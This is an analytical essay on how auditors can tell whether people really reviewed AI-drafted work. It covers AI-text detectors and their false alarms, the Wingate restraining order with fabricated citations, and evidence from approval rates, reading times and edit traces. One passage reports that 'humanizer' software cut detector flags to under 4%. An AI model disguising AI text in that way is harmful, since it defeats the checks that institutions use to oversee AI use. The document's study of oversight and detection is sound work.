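Detectors can score texts that nobody marked in advance, and one produced a far higher figure for another conference. In November 2025, Pangram ran its EditLens detector on the peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half of all the reviews showed some AI involvement.

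This is compatible with ICML's 1%, because ICML counted reviewers who had promised to use no AI and then submitted text containing two planted phrases. ICLR allowed AI assistance if reviewers disclosed it, and Pangram counted every review whose style its detector classified as fully AI-generated.

Emi checked for false alarms by running EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022. It labelled about 1 in 1,000 of them as lightly AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated, which is good evidence that it rarely mistakes purely human reviews for AI-generated ones. But reviews from 2022 can't be used to measure how often it mistakes AI-polished human reviews for AI-written ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) studied that problem with more than 50,000 reviews and found that popular detectors classify a "non-trivial fraction" of polished ones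 as AI-generated. It warns that the 21% may include reviews of mixed authorship.

Emi offers indirect evidence: reviews with more AI text gave papers higher scores on average. He argues that average scores should have been the same if reviewers had only asked AI to rephrase their opinions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI-generated ICLR reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. This suggests that AI influenced more than the wording. But reviewers who give generous scores may be more inclined to use AI, which would produce a gap in scores even if AI never changed anyone's opinion.

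ICLR ran two detectors on every review and alerted the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, only when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. The chairs then treated the result as one sign of possible low quality. The organizers did not want to penalise reviewers who had used AI to help with the writing but whose judgments were reasonable.

### Text that a person and an AI both shaped

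The dispute over the 21% is about text that mixes human and AI writing. Most reviewers who do their job will produce some, either by correcting an AI draft or by having AI polish their own notes.

Thai and colleagues, several of whom work for Pangram, designed EditLens for this problem. They had AI models edit human texts under 303 instructions, from fixing mistakes to adding detail, and measured how far each result had moved from its original. They then trained EditLens to estimate that distance from the edited version alone. It sorted test texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. For the AI-edited group, its F1 score, which falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms, was 86.8 out of 100. Pangram's earlier detector scored 43.2, and GPTZero, a competitor, scored 50.9. EditLens's average F1 score across the three groups fell from 90.4 to 85.0 on texts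 from an AI model that was not included in its training data.

A smaller public version of EditLens did much worse in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026). It classified only 52.5% of texts correctly and identified none of the AI-generated ones. The test used 200 texts, and the paper calls the analysis preliminary.

Shan and colleagues help to explain why mixed text is difficult to detect. They examined both texts that AI had written from scratch and 273,420 AI-edited versions of human texts. Writing from scratch raised lexical diversity and entropy, but editing raised lexical diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. The largest effect of editing was to reduce the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, a feature that had contributed little to recognising AI-generated text. AI editing therefore does not reproduce the consistent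 style of text that AI writes from scratch, and a detector that has learned to recognise that style may miss edited text.

The researchers used AUC to compare their formula with a public version of EditLens. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of another, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Detector | Human or AI-edited | AI-edited or AI-generated |
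|---|---|---|
| The 14-feature formula | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EditLens, public version | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Both together | 0.94 | 0.99 |

EditLens was good at detecting AI involvement in a text but worse at distinguishing AI editing from AI writing. Critics of the ICLR estimate suspect that it contains this error. The version in this test may be less accurate than the one Pangram used, so the result supports the critics' objection but doesn't show how much of the 21% is wrong.

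The newest models haven't eliminated the difficulty. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 96.5% of texts written entirely by AI, but in only 81% of those where a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the words. In one collection, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words.

Thai and colleagues also tested EditLens on AI texts that human experts had edited, which is the closest of their tests to a referee working from an AI draft. The AI score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.33 and dropped in 88.9% of documents. A low score doesn't reliably indicate thorough review, because a correct draft needs no changes and a referee can rewrite every sentence without opening the file. An auditor without the original draft also can't tell whether editing lowered the score or it was low from the start.

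### Who gets wrongly accused

The very low false-alarm rates apply to people who use no AI, and people who use it lightly and openly face a much greater risk of being flagged. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested 642 scholarly abstracts. Neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any originals from 2013 to 2015. After an AI rewrote those abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Those flags would be correct under a rule like ICML's Policy A, but under a rule that allows polishing they would be accusations against people who had complied, including many who write in a second language and use AI to correct their English.

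AI text was far harder to detect when someone deliberately disguised it. Karr and colleagues put the AI-written versions through a "humanizer", software made for this purpose, and the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them.

The risk may also depend on the subject. Pangram flagged 27% of the unmodified recent abstracts in theology but only 2% of those in chemistry. Some authors had probably used AI, so these aren't confirmed false alarms. But scores were higher for texts with many long and academic words, which suggests that some disciplines are more exposed to false alarms. The risk also depends on which labels count as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarm rate on essays written before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence results were included.

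Averages also obscure differences between individuals. Rao and colleagues point out that a reviewer whose natural style resembles AI writing will repeatedly trigger a style-based detector. A second or third flag against the same person is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because the same writing habits may have caused every flag.

Conferences nevertheless act on detector scores. NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, to be substantially human-written. It rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, mainly because of their Pangram scores, and requested evidence of compliance for another 123. Pangram divides each paper into passages and calculates the share that it classifies as AI-generated, and the scores depended heavily on passage length. With passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of papers scored at least 90%, compared with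 only 12.7% when passages were about 100 words long. The organizers chose the shorter passages, which was the more lenient setting. They also tested Pangram on permitted uses of AI, such as proofreading, and it flagged none of them, but the test used only ten text samples.

The authors who could appeal had to supply a version history from before and after they used AI. The organizers, like the Dutch appeal court in the Uber case, put the burden of proof on the party best placed to keep records. But a conference author is one person, who may have written every word and kept no earlier versions.

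### What a flag is worth

Suppose an office forbids its staff to use AI on their reports, and an auditor runs 1,000 signed reports through a detector that catches 91% of AI-edited texts and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. Shan and colleagues measured these rates for the public version of EditLens. The probability that a flagged report was AI-edited depends on how many of the 1,000 reports an AI edited.

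| AI-edited reports in 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 91 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 455 | 25 | 95% |

If *p* is the share of reports that an AI edited, the share of flags that are correct is 0.91*p* / (0.91*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). In an office where staff mostly obey the rule, nearly three in four flagged reports would come from people who had done nothing wrong. The auditor usually doesn't know *p*, since finding it is one reason to run the detector.

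False flags are almost no problem when the AI-generated reports are wholly AI-written. If an audit included 20 such reports, a detector that caught 97% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human texts would correctly flag about 19 and would produce a false flag in roughly one audit out of ten. An auditor can therefore put considerable trust in a good detector to distinguish a report that a person wrote alone from one that an AI wrote alone. A flag for AI editing is better treated as a reason to ask for other evidence, such as revision records.

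### Authorship and judgment

Even a perfect detector would not help the Nevada worker, because it would flag every ruling from the tool, including those that a referee had checked line by line. ICML's organizers likewise say that a flagged review shows only that the reviewer used AI at some point, and they make no claim about the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

*The Wall Street Journal* made the same distinction in August 2026, after Pangram classified an opinion article it had published by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller replied. His editor, Paul Gigot, said that what mattered was whether the article reflected the author's own argument, and that nobody could doubt it did. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process.

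Even when people form their own opinion first, an AI edit can change the opinion their text expresses. Abdulhai and colleagues gave AI models student essays about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. After a Claude model edited the essay for grammar, the conclusion was that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". A reviewer who signs such a text without rereading it signs a conclusion they didn't reach.

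Text written by a human can also contain an AI's conclusions. Rajendhran and colleagues gave 17 computer scientists outlines of AI-generated stories and had them write 50 stories from scratch. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of these as AI. The researchers' own detector, IdeaLens, reduces a text to an outline of what it says and then judges the outline. It flagged 68%. When AI wrote texts from detailed human plans, IdeaLens flagged 7% and Pangram flagged 92%. Claude Fable 5.2 has since detected AI ideas in 98% of human-written texts of the first kind.

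If the AI's refusal of unemployment benefits is correct, using such tools to find its ideas in a referee's ruling would not show that the referee had read the refusal and retyped it in different words. A ruling on benefits leaves far less room for invention than a story does, and a careful referee working alone should rely on much the same facts and the same statute as the AI.

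## Errors in signed documents as proof that no one checked

Some mistakes show that nobody checked a ruling, whether a person or an AI drafted it. Suppose the ruling against the warehouse worker quotes a sentence that isn't in the Nevada statute. Anyone who looked for the sentence would have found it missing, so either nobody looked or someone knowingly signed a false quotation. The worker can establish this by comparing the ruling with the statute, without a time log, an AI detector or the agency's cooperation.

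### Judge Wingate's restraining order

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Such an order lasts until a court can consider a longer block. Much of what Wingate's order described did not exist. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the errors that the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, later identified. A simple check would have exposed each one.

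| Error in the order | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, and two officials whom nobody had sued as defendants | Comparing the names with the lawsuit |
| Four phrases "quoted" from the act that are not in it | Searching the text of the act |
| Sworn declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and "may not even exist" | Opening the case file |
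| A claim, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law | Looking for the evidence in the case file |
| A citation to *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, an appeal decision that does not exist | Looking up the citation |

A judge who knew the case could have noticed the wrong parties by reading the order. But the invented decision has a plausible name, so an attentive reader without a legal database could easily miss it. It shows that nobody looked up the citation, though somebody may still have read the order.

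Lawyers for the state pointed out errors on 22 July, and the plaintiffs did not oppose a correction. The next day the court removed the order from its public docket, the official list of filings, and replaced it with a corrected version still dated 20 July. Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* on 28 July that the corrected order still cited *Cousins*, a case they could not find.

The state asked the court to restore the original order, and Wingate refused. He relied on a rule that lets courts correct clerical mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. The law firm Ropes & Gray quotes his holding that the court need not "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected".

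Wingate explained what had happened only after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him whether AI had played a part. In a letter of 21 October, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in his chambers had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant". Drafts there normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software. This early draft skipped that review and reached the docket by mistake, which he called "a lapse in human oversight". By "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result.

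This account could explain the first order, since an office that usually checks everything can still post an unchecked file by mistake. The corrected order is much harder to explain this way, because the court issued it after the state had pointed out fabrications in the first. Either the usual review took place and missed the kind of error that a citation check is supposed to catch, or the chambers skipped the review twice. Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his letter or say whether he had read either version before the court issued it.

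On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the longer-lasting injunction Wingate had since granted against the law and reassigned the case to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

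### Whether the judge still decided the case

When the Fifth Circuit heard the appeal, Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether the errors were serious. McDuff agreed that they were, "but it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

He may be right. Judges often decide a case and leave a clerk to draft the reasons. Wingate could have considered the plaintiffs' arguments, found them convincing and told the clerk to write an order granting their request. If he would have refused a weaker request, he exercised independent judgment about the result but not about the reasons he issued.

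However, some of the fabrications concerned facts that could affect the result. American courts grant a restraining order only if the plaintiffs would probably suffer serious harm without one, and the claim about the three universities concerned such harm. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. The order's text cannot answer that question. Its fabrications show that no one checked the document, but not whether the judge reached the result himself.

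An error also doesn't show who failed to check. On the day Wingate's court replaced its order, another federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew an opinion. It misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations from them, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Neals said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without authorisation or disclosure, as Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) recounts. A reader could have inferred from the errors that checking had failed at some point before the opinion was filed, but not whether the judge had relied on an intern's word, skimmed the opinion or never opened it.

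Sometimes even the person who signed can't say where the mistakes came from. In autumn 2025, prosecutors in Nevada County, California, filed documents containing falsehoods in four criminal cases after using AI to write or proofread them. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) describes a sworn declaration by Madison Maxwell, the former prosecutor who oversaw three of the cases. Maxwell cannot say with certainty which errors were her own. She also said that her supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI without giving them a policy or training, and had refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. A California appeals court has since assigned a judge to investigate the errors and look into possible sanctions against the district attorney.

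A reviewer should catch a false statement whether a colleague or an AI wrote it. The origin of an error therefore matters much less for deciding whether anyone checked than for deciding who should answer for the error and what the office should change.

### Why a clean document proves so little

A fabricated citation is strong evidence against a claim that someone reviewed the document, but the absence of one is hardly any evidence for it, because most AI drafts contain no fabricated citations even before review.

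Suppose that 5% of an office's AI drafts contain a crude error, such as an invented case. A careful reviewer removes 90% of these errors and a careless one removes none, so the error remains in 0.5% of the documents the careful reviewer signs and 5% of those the careless one signs. If an auditor initially considers the two types of reviewer equally likely and finds such an error in one document, the probability that the reviewer is careless rises from 50% to 91%. If the document has no such error, the probability falls only to 48.8%.

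The table repeats the calculation for drafts with fewer crude errors. The last column gives the chance that 200 documents signed by a reviewer who read nothing would contain no such errors.

| Drafts with a crude error | Probability of carelessness after finding one | Probability of carelessness after one clean document | Chance that 200 unread documents are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 48.8% | 0.004% |
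| 1% | 91% | 49.8% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 49.98% | 82% |

The second column stays the same because it depends only on how often careful reviewers miss such errors. An invented case therefore remains equally strong evidence that no one checked when AI tools improve, but an auditor will seldom find one. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who reads nothing will almost certainly be exposed within 200 documents, but at 0.1% the same reviewer will probably sign all 200 without an error.

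The 91% is a conclusion about the reviewer's general habits, which remain uncertain because careful people sometimes miss things. The conclusion about the passage itself is much firmer because, however careful Wingate's chambers usually were, nobody could have looked up *Cousins*, found it and confirmed that it supported the order.

Several errors in one document strengthen the case that the reviewer did not check it. If a careful reviewer had a 20% chance of missing each of the five kinds of error in Wingate's order, and the chances were independent, the reviewer would miss all five about three times in 10,000. The chances are probably not independent, because a reviewer who is too tired to compare the names may also be too tired to open the case file, but that reviewer did not check the document either.

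The calculation also assumes that someone looks for the errors. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that Wingate and Neals withdrew their opinions after litigants pointed out the mistakes. Mississippi's lawyers knew who the parties were and had good reason to read the order closely. A warehouse worker without a lawyer may never look up the statute cited in his refusal, so an agency can't infer from a lack of complaints that its rulings contain no false citations.

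### When software removes the evidence

Better AI models are only one reason why crude errors should become rarer. Nevada's benefits agency says it has already fixed a recurring error in which its tool cited the wrong law. Offices can also run the finished draft through a program that looks up every citation. Wingate's chambers already used a commercial citation checker that includes AI, although he wrote that his clerks verify its work. Once software has removed every nonexistent case, the citations look equally sound whether the judge studied the draft or signed it unread.

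Courts' responses to these scandals may speed up the change. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he receives it, and his staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so the rule should prevent another *Cousins*. But a printout does not show that anyone read the case or that it supports the sentence citing it. The misstated outcomes in Neals's opinion could have passed this check because the cases were real. PYMNTS reported that Neals has since adopted a written AI policy and improved his review process.

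New York's court system lets its employees use only approved AI tools, and only after a training course. Those conditions make competent review more likely, but they don't show whether a particular ruling was competently reviewed. A bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in November 2026 would make "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order a form of misconduct. The state's judicial conduct commission would determine how culpable the judge was and whether the fabrication affected the outcome.

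The bill has the advantage that anyone can verify the offence. But it gives judges much more reason to remove invented authorities, which they can do with software, than to examine the argument. A growing number of judges have this choice. In a Northwestern University survey of federal judges, also reported by the Queens Daily Eagle, more than 60% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily.

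### Bad reasoning is harder to use as proof

The mistakes that remain will increasingly be mistakes of reasoning. Suppose the warehouse worker testified that he walked out after his supervisor told him to go home. The AI draft reports this accurately, cites the right statute and concludes that he resigned. The conclusion is doubtful, but a referee could have read the whole transcript and agreed with it.

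An auditor who wants to use an unsound inference as evidence that no one reviewed a document must first establish that the inference is wrong. Anyone can confirm within minutes that a cited case does not exist, but two experienced referees might disagree about whether a worker resigned. Even if they agreed that the inference was unsound, the auditor would still need to know how often careful reviewers miss such errors. If careful reviewers let through half of the unsound inferences in their drafts and careless ones let through all of them, finding one would raise an initial 50% probability of carelessness to only 67%.

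The Fifth Circuit faced this problem in the same case, where the majority objected to the fabrications and also to what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law. The remark was sarcastic, but it also reflected real uncertainty about whose reasoning the panel was reading. Appeal courts regularly overturn rulings for misreading precedent, including rulings that judges carefully wrote themselves, so a misreading is weak evidence about whether a judge reviewed a draft.

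An auditor can avoid part of this difficulty by planting mistakes in drafts instead of relying on whatever the AI happened to get wrong. The auditor then knows in advance what the reviewer should have caught.

### Keeping the original

Even an obvious fabrication is useful only if the document survives. The Fifth Circuit could examine Wingate's first order because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. Smith wrote in a footnote that the panel was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that the state had done so. If the panel had seen only the corrected version, it would still have found *Cousins* but not the invented parties, quotations and declarations.

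Wingate removed the order because he did not want anyone, including people representing themselves, to cite it in later cases. He also pointed out that the docket recorded the replacement and that the clerk's office would keep a copy of the original. But the docket entry doesn't show what was wrong with the first version, and the public can't read the clerk's copy. The state had asked the court to restore the order as a superseded document, which would have warned people not to rely on it while leaving the errors open to inspection. The state argued, as News From The States reported, that the parties needed a complete record because an appeal was likely, and an appeal did follow.

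Offices that use AI drafts should issue each correction as a new, dated document and keep the faulty one. They should also save the AI's output before anyone edits it. If Nevada County had done so, Maxwell could have compared the output with her filings and identified many of her own errors. Saved drafts could also test Wingate's explanation. If his staff had prepared a reviewed version by 20 July but posted the wrong file, the reviewed version should still exist with a date on it.

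## What approval rates, reading times, edits and keystrokes show

An auditor can usually find a list of approvals and the times at which reviewers opened and signed each draft. If the office saves its AI drafts, the auditor can compare them with the signed documents. Some writing tools also record every keystroke. Careful and careless reviewers can produce the same figure in any of these records, so the auditor has to consider other explanations for it.

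### Approval rates

An approval rate is the share of AI drafts that reviewers accept, and it depends on what counts as acceptance. In May and June 2025, 17 tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google AI model for teaching, on a mathematics platform used by five British secondary schools. LearnLM drafted chat messages to pupils aged 13 to 15, and a tutor had to approve, edit or rewrite each one before the pupil saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports that the tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Including drafts in which the tutor changed only one or two characters raises the rate to 76.4%.

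The innocent explanation is that most of the drafts were good. Pupils who had a LearnLM session corrected their original mistake 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% for pupils who had a human tutor alone. But tutors supervised LearnLM throughout the trial, so the results can't show how much their review contributed. The tutors may have caught the few bad messages, or there may have been hardly any.

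The tutors may also have been too busy to read closely. When the researchers asked them which feature of LearnLM was most useful, 82.4% chose "supporting multiple students at the same time". A tutor who runs several conversations at once has less attention for each draft.

A later check could have helped decide between these explanations, but it covered only the 926 messages the tutors had edited or rewritten. The tutors went back through these after the trial and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The paper presents this as an error rate of 0.1% across all 3,617 drafts, even though any errors the tutors had missed would be among the 2,691 drafts they had approved unchanged. If other teachers had examined a random 300 of those and found no errors, we could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were wrong.

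Clinicians don't use most of the replies that AI drafts to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, and only 2.6% with minimal or no edits. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of their drafts.

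The tutors had to deal with every draft, whereas the doctors could ignore them, so these figures don't show that doctors check drafts more carefully than tutors do. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. A doctor who leaves a draft unused may have read it and found a mistake, or may never have looked at it. The quality of the drafts also affects how often they are used, since use in New York rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the AI.

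A record of which button a clinician clicked can overstate the use of AI text. At a university hospital in Groningen, clinicians answering a patient could start from an AI draft or a blank page. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, examined 919 replies and found that clinicians had started from the draft in 529 (58%). But in 302 of those, the final reply had less than a 10% word match with the draft. The researchers suspect that some clinicians clicked the draft button by accident and then deleted the text. An auditor who relied on the button alone would count 529 replies as using AI text, although only 227, about a quarter of the total, had a word match of 10% or more.

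### Reading times

A time log usually records two moments, such as when a reviewer opened a draft and when they signed it. An auditor can compare the interval with the shortest time in which a person could have read the text, calculated by dividing the number of words by a reading speed. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, used a typical adult speed of 238 words a minute to estimate how long doctors in Melbourne would need to read AI-drafted notes. The median note had 168 words, so reading it should take about 42 seconds.

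A doctor who signs such a note five seconds after first opening it can't have read it all, just as Cigna's doctors couldn't have read much in an average of 1.2 seconds. But an auditor should set a low minimum reading time, because some people read quickly and experienced reviewers skip standard paragraphs. Suppose 700 of the 1,200 words in a Nevada ruling are standard legal text. Reading the whole ruling at 238 words a minute takes about five minutes, but reading only the 500 new words at twice that speed takes about one. A referee who signs after 20 seconds has almost certainly not reviewed the ruling, but one who signs after three minutes may have read all the new text.

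The floor also depends on what the reviewer needs to read. If the hearing transcript has 9,000 words, checking the ruling against it adds about 38 minutes, more than the 10 to 30 minutes that Nevada expects review to take. But the referee held the hearing and may remember the testimony well enough to check the ruling without reading the transcript. An asylum official who works from an AI summary of an interview that a colleague conducted has no such memory, so the auditor should include the transcript in the floor.

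The test applies to individual files, so an auditor should list every signing that took less than the minimum reading time and ask about each one. Unless other records show that the signer read the draft earlier, such a short time disproves the claim that they read it.

The Groningen study shows how hard it is to interpret times above the floor. The hospital's logs recorded the time from when clinicians last viewed a message to when they started the reply, and from then to when they sent it. The table gives the medians for replies that kept at least 10% of the AI draft. The reading times in the second column assume 238 words a minute.

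| Median length of draft | Time needed to read it | Time before starting the reply | Time from starting to sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 words | 9 seconds | 56 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 53 words | 13 seconds | 53 seconds | 74 seconds |
| 100 words | 25 seconds | 55 seconds | 145 seconds |

In all three groups, the typical clinician had enough time to read the draft before starting the reply. But clinicians took no longer to start when the draft was long than when it was short, and we would expect a difference of about 16 seconds between the longest and shortest drafts if they had read the whole draft at that stage. Perhaps they read the long drafts while editing them, which would help to explain why the time from starting to sending rose so steeply with draft length. Or they may have skimmed the long drafts and spent the extra time typing, which would produce the same numbers in the log.

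Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues removed the 4% of messages where clinicians took more than ten minutes to start and another 4% where they spent more than six minutes writing. They reasonably assumed that interruptions had inflated these times. An auditor looking for unread drafts needs to examine the shortest times, where someone sent an AI reply within a few seconds, and a median does not show those cases.

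AI drafts seem to shift some time from writing to reading. Clinicians in Groningen who kept a substantial part of the draft spent longer before starting than those who began with a blank page (53 seconds against 34), but they spent less time writing, and their total time was almost the same. Hu and colleagues describe another study in which access to AI drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. We would expect more reading both from people who check a draft and from people who read it, like it and believe it.

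Faster work is just as ambiguous. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts in New York shortened message turnaround by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds per message. Clinicians may have spent less time typing, less time thinking about the patient's question, or both.

Long review times are weak evidence of review, and some logs barely measure reading. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied notes that doctors had dictated in 2016. They defined review time as the interval between the return of the typed note and the doctor's signature. The median was more than 23 hours and the longest was 146 days, and the doctors must have spent nearly all of that time on other things.

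Other systems stop the clock when the user is inactive. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists turned an AI draft into a report on a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents. The software recorded about 46.5 hours of work. It stopped counting after 15 minutes of inactivity, so it may have included some idle time, and it could not count proofreading on paper. Reading the final report of about 8,000 words takes 34 minutes. But the scientists drew on 79 papers, and if each was also 8,000 words long, one person would need about 44 hours to read them all once. The minimum time for a review is therefore much higher when it includes checking the sources. The recorded time could still have been enough for these scientists, because they worked as a group and probably knew some of the papers already.

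Auditors should also check whether reading times were measured or assumed. Akhlaghi and colleagues estimated that the AI tool saved the Melbourne doctors 7.1 hours, but they assumed that each doctor read each note at 238 words a minute. The estimate would have been the same even if the doctors had read only the passages they changed.

### Counting edits

An edit trace is the record of what a reviewer changed between the AI draft and the signed text, and when. The usual measure of the size of the change is edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "The worker is not eligible" to "The worker is eligible" reverses the ruling with only four deletions, three for the letters of "not" and one for a space. Replacing "quit" with "resigned" has a larger edit distance, seven, but changes nothing important.

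The LearnLM trial measured the tutors' changes by edit distance. The median change was 59 characters, or a few words. About 8% of changes were only one or two characters, and nearly all of these removed or replaced an emoji. The most common reason for an edit (44.3%) was to adjust the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. Another 19.5% changed the persona or tone. These edits are good evidence that the tutors were paying attention to the pupils, but much weaker evidence that they checked the mathematics.

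Other studies measure the percentage of words changed. In July and August 2024, doctors at the University of California, Davis tried an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the vendor's measure of how much the doctors edited, which is the number of word-level edits divided by the number of words in the final note. The median across 960 notes was 9.0%, and doctors left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

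The doctor who changed 1.9% of the words may have been careless, or may have had consultations that the tool could easily summarise. The same group of doctors assessed 356 drafts and found that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Suppose that rate also applied to the 960 notes, of which doctors left 143 (14.9%) unedited. About eight of those 143 would contain a serious error if doctors had chosen them without regard to their contents, but none would if doctors had left them alone because they were correct, so the share of unedited notes doesn't show which happened.

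Heavy editing doesn't show that a doctor is catching errors. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot gave a perfect quality score to all 26 drafts they assessed. Yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as family doctors, in the 21 notes for which the vendor had figures. They may simply have preferred to write notes differently. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that doctors edit for legal and workflow reasons as well as clinical ones, and that those who face more scrutiny over billing and legal liability put more effort into editing.

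Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time for early signs that doctors have become less vigilant. This works better than comparing doctors with one another, because it holds each doctor's habits roughly constant. But doctors would also make fewer edits if the AI tool improved, so the office would still have to check a sample of drafts for errors.

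### Edits of wording and edits of substance

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined what 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, changed in 200 edited notes. Software marked each word that a clinician had inserted, deleted or replaced. Eight researchers then sorted 713 edited passages by subject, and a passage could belong to several categories. Of these passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medication. Only 7.2% involved swaps between everyday and medical terms, and 4.5% involved changes to abbreviations.

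One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", replacing a meaningless dose of an epilepsy drug with a real one. A person who makes that change has read the line and compared it with what they know about the drug or the patient, so the edit is better evidence of judgment than the percentage of words changed. But Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the drafts or the clinicians' changes were correct, and they point out that readers can't tell from the text alone why someone made an edit. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so they couldn't measure how many errors remained in unedited notes.

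The importance of an edit has little to do with its size. The table lists some changes from these studies, with edit distances that ignore capitalization. The first two are the corrections needed for speech recognition errors that Zhou and colleagues recorded.

| Change | Edit distance | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "adequate" to "inadequate" | 2 | Reverses whether an examination could rule out a tumour | Zhou and colleagues |
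| "no distal biliary obstruction" to "distal biliary obstruction" | 3 | Records a blocked bile duct | Zhou and colleagues |
| "pain" to "myalgia" | 5 | Replaces an everyday word with a medical one | Guo and colleagues |
| "Medium" to "Low" | 6 | Lowers the stated confidence that humans have weakened an ocean current | Buck and colleagues |

A reviewer could rewrite a whole page of a medical note for style, producing a very large edit distance, and still miss the one error that mattered, the word "adequate". An auditor can partly correct for this by first reading any changes to negations, numbers, names, doses and conclusions.

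Measures based on whole sentences have a similar weakness. Buck and colleagues counted a sentence in the AI draft as retained if the final report contained a sentence on the same theme. The climate scientists retained 123 of the 131 draft sentences (93.9%), yet 168 of the 288 sentences in the final report (58.3%) had no counterpart in the draft. Either figure could be quoted alone, the first as evidence that the scientists had accepted the AI's work and the second as evidence that they had done most of the work themselves.

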